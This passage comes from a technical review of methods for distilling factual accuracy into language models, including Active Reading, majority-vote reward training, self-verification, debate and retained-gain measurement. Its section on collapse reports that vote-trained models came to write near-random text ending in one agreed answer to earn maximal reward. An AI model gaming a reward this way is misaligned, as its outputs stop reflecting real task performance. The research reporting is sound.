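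The memory helped more with judging answers than with writing them. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model can spot hallucinations, average accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.1%, compared with about 50% for guessing. This resembles the invented-disease experiments, in which models could recognize the right cure before they could name it. Mistral's pretraining data probably included much of Wikipedia, so ResMem may have mainly made facts the model had already learned easier to recall, though the experiment doesn't separate this from learning new ones.

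### Restating a fact in many ways

A student needs to be trained on a fact presented in several ways to use it in answers to new questions. For context distillation, *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) distinguishes between distilling a document with one question and with many. Using one question teaches the student to behave as if it had read the document when answering that question, while using many is more robust.

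*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond generating questions. In Active Reading, a model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline, linking a new fact to a familiar one or explaining a concept in different words. The model then applies each strategy separately, and the texts it writes become training data. The student trains on these texts instead of a teacher's probabilities, but the principle is similar, because a model that can see the document provides the training data and the student must later answer without the document.

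The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Wikipedia articles behind 3,449 difficult factual questions, and separately on company filings for FinanceBench, a set of financial questions. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words.

| Llama 3.1 8B unless noted | Wikipedia questions | FinanceBench |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 6.0% |
| Repeating the original documents | 15.9% | 10.5% |
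| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 17.6% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 17.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test's type of question | 66.3% | 25.2% |
| No extra training, right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 44.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, right document in the prompt | 90.6% | 57.4% |

On the Wikipedia questions, the trained model did as well without the document as the original model did with the right document. But the original model was poor at answering from documents. The larger model answered 90.6% of the same questions correctly with the document, 24 points more than the trained model did without it. On FinanceBench, where many questions require calculation or reasoning, even the original 8B model did much better with the document than the trained model did without it. Jessy Lin and colleagues note that models using modern retrieval systems reportedly do almost as well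 as models given the right document.

Variety seems to explain much of Active Reading's advantage. The generated questions and answers covered slightly more of the tested facts than Active Reading's text did, but the model learned less from them. Both they and the paraphrases were less varied than Active Reading's text, and both methods stopped improving as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words.

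Training exposed the model to each article's content many times. The Wikipedia set made up about 0.1% of the encyclopedia's 6 million articles, so each article received several hundred thousand generated words on average. In the cyclone experiment, Talaei and colleagues made eight passes through 1,129 questions, or about 9,000 practice answers for one article. Repeating the original documents gave poor results, which shows that the repetition also has to be varied.

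The 8B student did not benefit from having a larger model write its Active Reading texts. It scored 62.3% with texts from Llama 70B and 66.3% with texts it generated itself. This fits the preference-training results, where a student also learned best from its own answers, though the difference here was small.

### Making room for more documents

Facts that a student learns from a few documents can become harder to recall as the collection grows. When Jessy Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The errors were often plausible; one model, for example, named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in a different year.

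They recovered the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, and mixing in much more ordinary pretraining text. They then applied Active Reading to all of Wikipedia, which took a trillion tokens of generated text. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, up from 7.3%, while Llama's 405-billion-parameter version scored 17.1%. The new score is still far below the 66.3% that the same kind of model reached on SimpleQA's Wikipedia questions after studying only the relevant articles.

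Figuerola Hurtado's *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) examined the same problem with LoRA adapters, which leave the original weights frozen and add the product of two narrow matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. The width of the narrow matrices, called the rank, limits how much the adapter can change the model. Figuerola Hurtado trained adapters for a small Gemma 4 model on collections of up to 99 documents, then asked closed-book questions about claims from those documents.

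| Documents | Rank | Learning rate | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.00004 | 71.1% |
| 50 | 64 | 0.00004 | 50.0% |
| 50 | 128 | 0.00004 | 64.0% |
| 99 | 128 | 0.00004 | 55.2% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00004 | 46.7% |
| 99 | 256 | 0.00002 | 61.6% |

Doubling the number of documents at a fixed adapter rank reduced accuracy, and doubling the rank recovered part of the loss. The largest adapter did worse at first, but only because it needed a lower learning rate. This pattern is based on two doublings with one run of each setting, so the exact ranks are unlikely to carry over to other models.

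Once the adapter was large enough, improving the training examples helped more than adding capacity. With 15 documents, Figuerola Hurtado shortened the reference answers to between one and six words, dropped trivia and removed duplicates. The share of questions answered correctly rose from 55.6% to 84.2%. Short answers are probably easier to learn, but each claim supplied both training and test questions, so the cleanup probably made the test easier too.

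On those 15 documents, the original model answered 58.9% of questions correctly when BM25 supplied five passages, and 65.6% when it was given the right passage. The adapter scored higher than both, at 84.2%, but the scoring program favored the short answers that the adapter had learned to give. Figuerola Hurtado treats the retrieval scores as a lower bound. BM25 included the right passage among its five results 86% of the time, so a better reader could have scored much higher with the same search results.

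### Choosing what the teacher sees

Giving the teacher more text doesn't always improve its teaching. *Sample-Efficient Parametric Learning from Natural Language* (2026) divides the extra text into units and shows the teacher only those that apply to each question. This gave better practice answers than showing it all the text for every question. For a factual question, the equivalent would be to show the teacher the passage about Ma's birth instead of his entire Wikipedia page.

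In *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the teacher's evidence while training three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. One teacher was given a full worked solution, averaging 657 tokens. Others were given only the answer or a short hint, such as the type of problem, averaging 18 to 39 tokens. The best hints beat the full solution by 1.4 points for the 4-billion-parameter student and 1.6 points for the 8-billion one. The smallest student, with 1.7 billion parameters, did best with the full solution, by 0.3 points.

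The full solution changed the teacher's predictions the most at every size, so a developer can't choose the evidence just by finding the biggest gap between teacher and student. Kanghui Tian and colleagues suggest that a worked solution may tie the teacher to one method, even when the student has started on another. But the advantage of short hints may not extend to facts. A capable model can often solve a problem once it knows what type it is, but it can't work out a violinist's birth year from a hint that the question is about a violinist.

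## Distilling majority votes, self-questioning and debate

A teacher that reads evidence can supply facts the student never learned. When no suitable source of evidence is available, a developer can still turn the student itself into a better teacher by having it answer the same question many times, question its own draft, or debate copies of itself. The student can then learn only to make better use of the knowledge already in its weights.

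### When a majority vote beats a single answer

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, the simplest of these procedures, which samples many answers and keeps the most common one. Yu and colleagues measured its effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Llama-2-70B-chat solved 52.8% of them with one written-out solution and 59.4% with a vote over ten, which took ten times as many tokens.

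Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each vote is independently right with probability *p*. Five votes give the right result when at least three of them are right, which has the probability:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

The chance of a correct answer rises from 60% to 68% on some questions but falls from 40% to 32% on others. The table shows the effect on a set of questions divided equally between these two kinds.

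| | One answer | 5 votes | 25 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the easier questions | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the harder questions | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs give the same answer | 52% | 57% | 74% |

As the developer collects more votes, the answers become more uniform, but average accuracy stays at 50%. Anyone who measured only how consistent the answers were would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

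Most questions have more than two possible answers, so the right one can win with less than half the votes. If a model names the right birthplace 35% of the time and spreads the rest of its answers over ten other cities, voting will usually find the right one. If it instead names the same wrong city 40% of the time, adding votes makes that city more likely to win. Voting therefore improves accuracy on a set of questions when the right answer is the model's most common answer often enough for the gains to outweigh the losses on the other questions. This is probably more common in arithmetic, where mistakes produce many different wrong numbers, than with popular misconceptions, where mistakes produce the same wrong answer.

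Voting can replace a small model's correct answer with a wrong one. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five-sample votes with single answers from two models of about a billion parameters or fewer, each at two levels of numerical precision. On two sets of mathematics problems, voting changed 4–12.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 3–10.5% from right to wrong. Accuracy rose in seven of the eight comparisons and fell by three points in the other. In 80–90% of the cases where voting made a right answer wrong, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes.

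Samples from one model all come from the same probability distribution, so adding votes identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, even if that answer is wrong. Using different models can correct errors if the models make different mistakes. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), votes across several models picked better solutions from a fixed pool of 12 than self-consistency did on all seven benchmarks, by 0.5 to 20 points. But models also share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By the usual formula, 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21), the ten provide about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

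### From votes to training targets

In 2022, Jiaxin Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own solutions that reached the majority answer. Archiki Prasad and colleagues later used preference training to make the most common answer more likely relative to a rare one. FactTune's agreement version applied a similar idea to separate claims in biographies. A developer can also train a model to state the level of agreement as its confidence.

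Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, note that such methods usually stop after one or a few rounds. Their method, Self-Rewarded Training, repeats the vote throughout reward training. The student writes 32 solutions to each problem. Solutions that reach the most common answer get a reward of one, and the others get zero. Test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues developed at about the same time, uses the same reward. *SeRL* (2025) presents another method of this kind and states the aim as reaching the accuracy of a majority vote with a single response.

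The early results were good. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of math problems without using the answers, then tested it on problems from other competitions. At its best, the student was about twice as accurate as the original model. On two of the three collections, it matched a student rewarded using the true answers.

A student can outperform the vote it learned from. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a result from Zuo and colleagues on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The original Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.4% by majority vote over 64 answers, and the trained model's single answers were more accurate than that on average. The model was trained on the test questions, but without their answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improvement during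 use from "training-time amortization", which helps only after separate offline training. A developer who wants a single-pass model for new questions needs the second kind.

The voting arithmetic treats each question separately, so it can't explain how a student beats the vote. Wilson and colleagues point out that each training step updates shared weights using hundreds of problems at once. A problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong labels push the weights in unrelated directions, their effects largely cancel, while the right labels reinforce one another.

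They tested this by corrupting true labels in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping about 20% of the labels at random left the estimated cosine at 1. Flipping the same share systematically, by mislabeling the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, reduced it to 0.29. The errors in majority votes behaved like the random ones. After 20 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 difficult test problems where it had been wrong, although the model had not trained on any of them.

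Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, training on votes raised the accuracy of single answers by 24 points, and training on true labels raised it by 26. The difference was larger for majority votes over 64 answers, where training on votes raised accuracy only from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training on true labels raised it to 84.5%. The vote-trained student had mostly learned to give in one attempt the answers it could already find by voting.

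Wilson and colleagues predict that votes will work less well where many questions share an error, as with common misconceptions. Learning one isolated fact also rarely helps with another, whereas learning a better way to set up equations helps with many problems. The gains on mathematics therefore probably overstate what vote training can do for factual answers.

### Collapse when a model trains on its own votes

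Prolonged training on votes can destroy the initial gains. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the reward objective with a KL penalty of weight β. The majority answer earns a reward of 1 and every other answer earns 0, so a round of training that reached its optimum would multiply the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β).

Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time. With β = 1, the first round raises the wrong answer to 69% and cuts the right one to 20%. After three rounds, they are at 94% and 4%. Real training moves only part of the way in each round, but He and colleagues proved that if the same answer keeps winning the vote and training keeps making it more likely, the model will eventually give that answer every time.

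Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on 25 problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence, which has a similar effect to voting. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's initial preference. Its answer changed from wrong to right on two of the others and from right to wrong on one. Training the same model on majority votes over about 17,000 competition problems at first matched or beat training on true answers, but accuracy then fell. The most stable settings that He and colleagues found delayed this collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

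Shafayat and colleagues saw the same pattern on the same collection of problems. Accuracy peaked after 400–600 steps and then dropped sharply, while the reward jumped. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. These outputs earned the maximum reward because their final answers all agreed.

Collapse can also be less obvious. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the vote-trained model still reasoned in a mostly orderly way but put a consistent wrong answer in the final-answer box. Its mathematics scores fell substantially. Its scores on code and on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, stayed similar, so a developer who monitored only those tests would have missed the problem.

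Shafayat and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of questions with correct answers and stopping training when accuracy on that set peaks. In another study, He and colleagues found that small training sets also prevented collapse, because they changed the model's behavior only locally.

Another option is to reward rare answers as well as common ones. Hwang and Hwang (2026) showed in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* that a large enough bonus for rare answers stops one answer from taking over. On MATH-500, the bonus raised the chance that at least one of 32 answers was right but made single answers less accurate. They also proved that exploration that treats all answers alike keeps them in their original order of probability. Such exploration can keep the right answer among the samples, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong one that started out ahead. This may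 suit a system that checks many samples later, but not a model that answers once.

He and colleagues expect rewards from outside the model, such as those from running a program or checking a formal proof, to avoid this limit. Looking up sources can do the same for facts, although the results are less reliable.

### Distilling System 2 into System 1

Psychologists call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. Yu and colleagues borrowed these terms for answering directly and for answering after intermediate steps. Besides Rephrase and Respond, the two-step method in the coin-flip experiment, they tried to distill three others:

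- In System 2 Attention, the model rewrites the prompt to remove opinions and irrelevant material before answering.
- In Branch-Solve-Merge, it compares two chatbot answers by listing criteria, scoring the answers on each one separately, and averaging the scores.
- In chain-of-thought, it writes out its reasoning before the answer.

Yu and colleagues had no reference answers in the training data, so they used agreement to decide which of the teacher's results to keep. For Rephrase and Respond, they sampled eight times at a step, took the majority answer, and dropped questions that had no majority. For System 2 Attention, they drew 20 answers and had the model compose the most consistent final answer from them. For Branch-Solve-Merge, they ran each comparison twice, with the two chatbot answers in opposite orders, and dropped the comparison if the winner changed. They then discarded the intermediate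 steps and fine-tuned the student on the questions and final results.

| Procedure and task | Direct | With the procedure | Distilled | Tokens, procedure and distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase and Respond, joining last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 42 and 26 |
| Rephrase and Respond, coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 112 and 50 |
| System 2 Attention, trivia with a misleading opinion | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 147 and 56 |
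| Branch-Solve-Merge, agreement with human judges | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 2,118 and 4 |
| Chain-of-thought, GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 270 and 18 |

The direct score for GSM8K comes from a prompt with eight sample questions and answers but no reasoning.

The largest improvement was on a simple task, joining the last letters of words, such as turning "Edgar Bob" into "rb". The student did far better than its teacher, partly because of the filter. Without the filter, the student scored 87.5%. Training on the task also helped, since a student trained on filtered direct answers, without any rephrasing, reached 69.5%.

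The trivia experiment is the most relevant to truthfulness. Some questions included a user's opinion that could sway the model toward a wrong answer. The original model scored 73.8% on questions without such an opinion and 51.6% on those with one, so it evidently had knowledge it wasn't using. Distillation taught it to resist the opinion, raising its score on the misleading questions to 81.3%. Skipping the consistency step lowered that score to 78.6%. Distillation also raised the score on the neutral questions to 78.6%, but there were only 50 of them, so that increase is weak evidence.

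Distilling Branch-Solve-Merge gave the largest savings because the student only had to name the better answer. The student's verdict also changed with the order of the two answers less often, in 12.2% of cases compared with 30.4% for the full procedure.

Distilling chain-of-thought on GSM8K failed, and voting over ten samples raised the student's score only to 7.4%. Errors in the training answers can't be the main reason. About 43% of those answers were wrong, so a student that had learned to produce answers of the same quality would have scored about 57%. Yu and colleagues say only that these problems need a different kind of reasoning. The likely explanation is that a model does part of the calculation by writing out the steps. Each intermediate result becomes input for the next step, whereas a student that answers immediately must do all the arithmetic within a fixed number of network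 layers.

Yu and colleagues mention another method, from Yuntian Deng and colleagues, that removes the reasoning gradually during training. This works much better than removing it all at once, but not as well as writing the reasoning out. Vote-based reward training avoids this loss because the student keeps its reasoning and drops only the repeated attempts. This may also be safer for factual questions, because reasoning helps models recall facts they can't produce directly.

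### Chain-of-Verification and attempts to train it in

Shehzaad Dhuliawala and colleagues introduced Chain-of-Verification in 2023. Applied to the faulty biography of Yo-Yo Ma, it would work like this:

1. The model writes a draft that describes Ma as a flutist born in 1951.
2. It writes questions that test the draft, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" and "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?"
3. It answers each question in a separate prompt that leaves out the draft, so that it can't copy the draft's mistakes.
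4. It compares the new answers with the draft and writes a corrected version.

In some versions, the model answers the questions together or with the draft in view, which uses less compute but makes it more likely to copy errors. With separate prompts, checking 23 claims takes 26 model calls. The method works when a model is more reliable at answering a short question than at stating the same fact in the middle of a long answer. If the model also answers "1951" to the separate question, the check misses the error.

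Nobody seems to have published a direct test of distilling Chain-of-Verification by training a student to write the corrected version straight away. The closest experiment is probably Becker and colleagues' Recall Rewrite, which put separate questions to the pretrained model and used its answers to decide which claims stayed in the training text. Like FactTune's agreement version, which also turns claims into questions, it seems to have taught the student mainly what to leave out.

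### Self-Verified Distillation

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained models on solutions that had passed a longer series of self-checks. They started with questions about mathematics, science and programming, and discarded the answers that came with them. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each question and then judged every solution in three stages:

1. It guessed the question from the solution alone and checked whether the guess matched the real question. A mismatch suggests that the solution answers something else.
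2. It looked for errors of fact and logic.
3. It judged whether the solution was correct overall.

The model repeated each stage five times, and a single negative verdict was enough to reject a solution. The student then trained on the accepted solutions, including their reasoning.

Lee and Liang also ran the same checks at answer time, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. Writing the solutions took 8 calls, and checking them took up to 160 because the first stage needs two calls. The table compares the two approaches on recent competition problems.

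| Model and test | Original, 1 call | Checks at answer time, up to 168 calls | Distilled, 1 call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, AIME 2026 | 9.7% | 10.7% | 12.7% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HMMT 2025 | 6.7% | 9.3% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 68.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 39.3% | 45.3% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2026 | 62.0% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HMMT 2025 | 42.3% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

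The distilled student did better in five of the six comparisons, though often only slightly. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 4B student's 1.3-point lead there is less than half a problem. This is still a strong result for a model that makes one call instead of 168. The 4B model's average gain on the two mathematics tests was 8.4 points. The 16.7-point gain given in the paper's abstract is the sum of its gains on both tests.

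The filter was essential for programming, where training on unfiltered solutions made the 4B model worse than it was before training. For mathematics, asking only whether a solution was correct, with the same number of repetitions, gave an average gain of 4.9 points instead of 8.4. Stricter checks did not always help, because they could leave too little training data when there were few solutions per question.

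None of the tests measured simple factual recall. Science scores improved, with the 4B model rising from 50.8% to 60.4% on the graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond, but these require reasoning as well as knowledge. A model can find a faulty step by working through a solution again, but it has no comparable way to discover that it remembers a wrong birth year. Lee and Liang warn that training on self-generated data can reinforce systematic mistakes and make a model more confident in flawed reasoning.

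### Debate on facts and on mathematics

Many recent debate experiments use a more cooperative version by Yilun Du and colleagues, which *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes, instead of having two copies of a model argue before a judge. Several models, or copies of one model, first answer the question separately and give their reasoning. In each later round, every model reads all the latest answers, including its own, and writes a new one. After a fixed number of rounds, the software usually takes the most common answer.

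A debate among three models over three rounds takes nine calls, so the fair comparison is a nine-sample vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) makes this comparison, but most of its models solved nearly all the problems in one mathematics test without help. Of two weaker models, Llama-3.2-3B did better with debate (37%, against 29% with voting), while Mistral-7B did worse (9%, against 18%).

Debate seems to help less with facts than with calculation. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) reports these scores for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, alone and after two rounds of Du and colleagues' version:

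| Questions | Alone | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: arithmetic | 42.0% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics: GSM8K | 38.2% | 62.7% |
| Knowledge: professional medicine | 55.6% | 57.6% |
| Knowledge: everyday common sense | 60.4% | 64.4% |

Some of these gains may come from having several answers rather than from discussing them. The difference between subjects makes sense, though, because a model can spot a mistake in another model's calculation but has little to check when two answers make conflicting claims about a drug's side effects.

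Distilling debate for factual questions can therefore preserve only a small gain. In *Mixture of Debaters*, Liang, Gong and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and used the known answers to sort them into right and wrong. They then trained the model to write a right answer after reading a prompt that contained a mixture of both. Some examples taught it to abandon an error, and others taught it to keep a right answer despite misleading alternatives. The trained model uses small added networks that specialize in different parts of the debate, and it can answer in a single round.

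On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, LLaVA-v1.6-13B scored 55.4% alone and 56.0% both with ordinary debate and after this training. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 62.8% alone, 63.2% with debate and 63.7% after training. After training, single-round answers did at least as well as debate, but all the gains were under one point. On MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, the Qwen model fell from 53.1% to 48.3% with debate and to 46.4% after training. The training also relied on known answers, so these results don't show what models can learn from debate without them. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier method, called Debate, Reflect, and Distill, that trains a student model on records of debates.

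*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains models to debate mathematics problems better, so the system still has to hold a debate for every question. Three models write first answers, then three critics read them and write new answers. A critic gets a larger reward for a right answer when most of the first answers were wrong, which discourages it from repeating the consensus. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 39.9% for the original 1.5-billion-parameter model to 41.9%.

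## Measuring how much factuality survives

Comparing a trained student with the model it started from shows whether training helped. To find out how much of a checking procedure the student can replace, a developer also has to test the original model with the procedure running, and give all three systems the same questions. Retained gain is the share of the procedure's improvement that the student keeps:

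retained gain = (distilled score − base score) / (score with checking − base score)

It is 0% if the student scores no better than the base model, and 100% if it matches the base model with checking.

### A worked example from household tasks

*Fine-Tuning with RAG for Improving LLM Learning of New Skills* (Ibrahim, Rozanov and Rei, 2025) tested all three systems on ALFWorld, a text simulation of a household. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means finding relevant text and adding it to the prompt. A typical ALFWorld task is to cool a mug in the fridge and put it on a shelf. The model types one command at a time, reads the result, and has 50 steps to finish.

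The researchers ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,200 training tasks. They used GPT-4o to turn the failed attempts into short hints, such as checking that a container is open before putting something inside. The version with retrieval received three relevant hints at the start of each task. To make the student, the researchers deleted the hints from that version's successful attempts and fine-tuned the model on the result.

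On 134 test tasks in unfamiliar rooms, the base model succeeded 11.19% of the time, the version with hints 73.13%, and the student, working without hints, 68.66%:

(68.66 − 11.19) / (73.13 − 11.19) = 57.47 / 61.94 ≈ 93%

This experiment measured skill at tasks in a simulated household, not recall of facts. These skills carry over between tasks far more than isolated facts do, so the 93% is not an estimate of how much factuality survives distillation.

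Much of the improvement may also have had little to do with the hints. The same model scored 50.00% after fine-tuning on successful attempts it had made without them, a gain two-thirds as large as the student's. To measure what the checks added, a developer needs a fourth system, trained the same way on unchecked answers.

In a single run, the student completed 92 tasks and the version with hints completed 98. Treating the results as independent samples gives a 95% interval for the retained gain of roughly 76% to 110%. The student used slightly more tokens per task (about 67,600 compared with 62,700), so a high retained gain doesn't guarantee lower token use.

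### When the ratio misleads

Ibrahim and colleagues' other results show how retained gain can break down. They used two prompt formats. ReAct has the model write out a thought before acting, and StateAct also has it keep track of its goal, location and inventory. They left out the written thoughts for WebShop, a shopping task set in a simulated online store.

| Model and task | Base | With hints | Distilled | Retained gain |
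|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, ReAct, household | 11% | 73% | 69% | 93% |
| 7B, StateAct, household | 42% | 69% | 79% | 135% |
| 14B, ReAct, household | 78% | 79% | 93% | 1,000% |
| 7B, ReAct, shopping | 19% | 9% | 31% | −120% |

Hints helped the 14-billion-parameter model complete only two more household tasks, while distillation helped it complete 20 more, so the retained gain is 1,000%. If the hints had helped with one task instead of two, the figure would have been 2,000%. In the shopping task, the hints lowered the model's success rate to 9%, so the student's retained gain is negative even though the student did better than the base model. A student that had also dropped to 9% would have had a retained gain of 100%. Retained gain is only meaningful when checking clearly improves the base model, and a developer should always report the three scores used to calculate it.

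Factual questions often fail this condition, because retrieval doesn't always help with them. ResMem's retained gain would be negative, for example, since Han and colleagues found that adding search to the unaided model lowered its average score. The result can also depend on how the developer scores the answers. *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering* (2026) used three automatic quality measures to score a Llama model's answers to NQ-Open, a set of real search questions. Retrieval barely changed one measure (0.795 to 0.803), raised another (0.306 to 0.345), and lowered the third (0.439 to 0.329).

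A student looks better when it is compared with a weak checking procedure. Jessy Lin and colleagues raised a small model's score on Wikipedia questions by giving it the right document. The Active Reading student, built on the same small model, retained all of that gain, but it would have retained only 71% if the target had been the larger model's score with the document.

*Efficient LLM Distillation for Bangladesh Legal Context* (2026) reports scores of 0.11 for a distilled student without retrieval, 0.23 for the untrained model with retrieval, and 0.47 for the student with retrieval. These scores suggest that the student still needs the legal texts, but the comparison omits the untrained model's score without retrieval, so we can't calculate the retained gain. The scores also measure word overlap with the teacher's answers, so copying the teacher's mistakes would raise a student's score.

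*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) provides a much cleaner example with facts. The researchers used on-policy self-distillation to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its training data ended. They asked it both direct questions and indirect ones, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year.

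| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0% | 0% |
| Base, with the right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Distilled | 89% | 98% |

The distilled student retained 98% of the gain on both kinds of question, while supervised training retained 88% on direct questions and 80% on indirect ones. The comparison assumes a search program that always finds the right article, so a real one would be easier to match. Distillation also had a side effect these scores would not measure: the student sometimes began its answers with phrases like "Based on the text..." when it had no text.

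### Questions that separate memorizing from a general change

The disaster experiment shows that a student can absorb new facts, but not that it became more truthful about anything else. To separate the two, a developer needs several sets of test questions. Suppose the training data included the fact that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris in 1955:

| Test set | Example | What a good score suggests |
|---|---|---|
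| Trained facts, reworded | Which famous cellist was born in Paris in 1955? | The student learned the fact, not just a sentence |
| Facts never trained | When was another well-known cellist born? | The training changed how the student answers in general |
| Rare facts | When was a little-known violinist born? | The student either knows unusual facts or avoids guessing |
| Two facts joined | Who was president of France when Ma was born? | The student can use the fact, not just recite it |
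| Facts that have since changed | Who conducts an orchestra that recently replaced its conductor? | The student's knowledge is up to date |

If the student's scores rise on reworded versions of its training facts but not on facts it wasn't trained on, it has mostly memorized answers. Memorization may be enough for a fixed collection, such as a company's product manuals, but it won't help with other questions. If scores fall on facts outside the training set, training on the new facts has probably disrupted older knowledge or led the student to guess.

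If scores rise on both sets, the training has probably changed the student's general behavior. FactTune passed this test with people absent from its training data. *PrismRAG* (2025) reports a similar effect from a different kind of training, in which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct hallucinated less on four sets of closed-book questions after learning from examples that included search documents. To see what changed, a developer should count right, wrong and declined answers separately. More right answers suggest better recall, while fewer wrong answers with no increase in right ones suggest that the student has become more cautious.

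Rare facts help test this interpretation. A student that has become better at choosing among partly learned answers should improve most on subjects that appear moderately often in its training text, and much less on obscure ones. If it starts to answer many held-out questions about obscure people correctly, the developer should check whether the test questions leaked into the training data.

A student that handles reworded questions but fails questions that combine two facts can recite a fact but not use it. The failure could also come from trouble with the other fact, so the developer should test each fact separately as well. When a fact has changed, a student that gives the old answer may have learned its training label perfectly, so a low score on changed facts means that the labels are out of date rather than that distillation failed.

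Training can also make a student apply a new fact too widely. After teaching models that the invented drug Hoibalbali cures an invented disease, Davidson and colleagues asked them control questions, such as whether the drug cures malaria. Accuracy on these questions stayed close to its starting level, so the models had not simply learned to associate Hoibalbali with every disease.

### What later training does to earlier facts

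A student that passes all these tests can still lose what it learned when the developer next updates it. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught 20 invented facts to Qwen3-4B in sequence, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C.

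In one version, the model trained repeatedly on the same sentence in two formats. In another, it trained on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. Some of the new test questions asked for the fact itself, while others, such as whether a Zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, required the model to use it. Strict grading required the right conclusion, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that stated the fact without answering the question.

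Immediately after learning a fact from a repeated sentence, models scored 26–28 percentage points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading. The difference was only 3–4 points when they learned from varied examples. Training on the repeated sentence for eight times as long did not consistently improve scores on the questions that required using the fact.

The researchers also tried distillation from a teacher that had the fact in its prompt. After the 20th fact, they tested each model on the first 19 under strict grading:

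| How the model learned every fact | Correct answers about the first 19 |
|---|---|
| Supervised training, repeated sentence | 1% |
| Off-policy distillation | 13% |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27% |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31% |
| Supervised training, varied examples | 46% |

On a second set of invented facts, supervised training scored 2.9% with repeated sentences and 36.8% with varied examples. Supervised training on varied examples beat distillation here, but distillation won in the disaster experiment. The best method may depend on whether the facts arrive together or one at a time, although the two experiments also differed in their models and training examples.

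O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether retention depends on how a model learns the original fact or on how it learns later ones. They taught the model one fact and then ten more, and repeated this for 24 original facts. The model answered only 8–9% of questions about the original fact when the later facts came as repeated sentences, compared with 44–48% when they came as varied examples. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. A developer therefore can't protect a fact just by teaching it well, because a narrow update months later could make it unusable.

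The model may have retained facts it could no longer state. In the 20-fact experiment with repeated sentences, there were 54 cases in which the model failed every question about an earlier fact. In the median case, the statement of that fact kept 69% of the increase in log probability it had gained from training. About two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact learned later, so the newer facts seem to have interfered with recall of the earlier ones.

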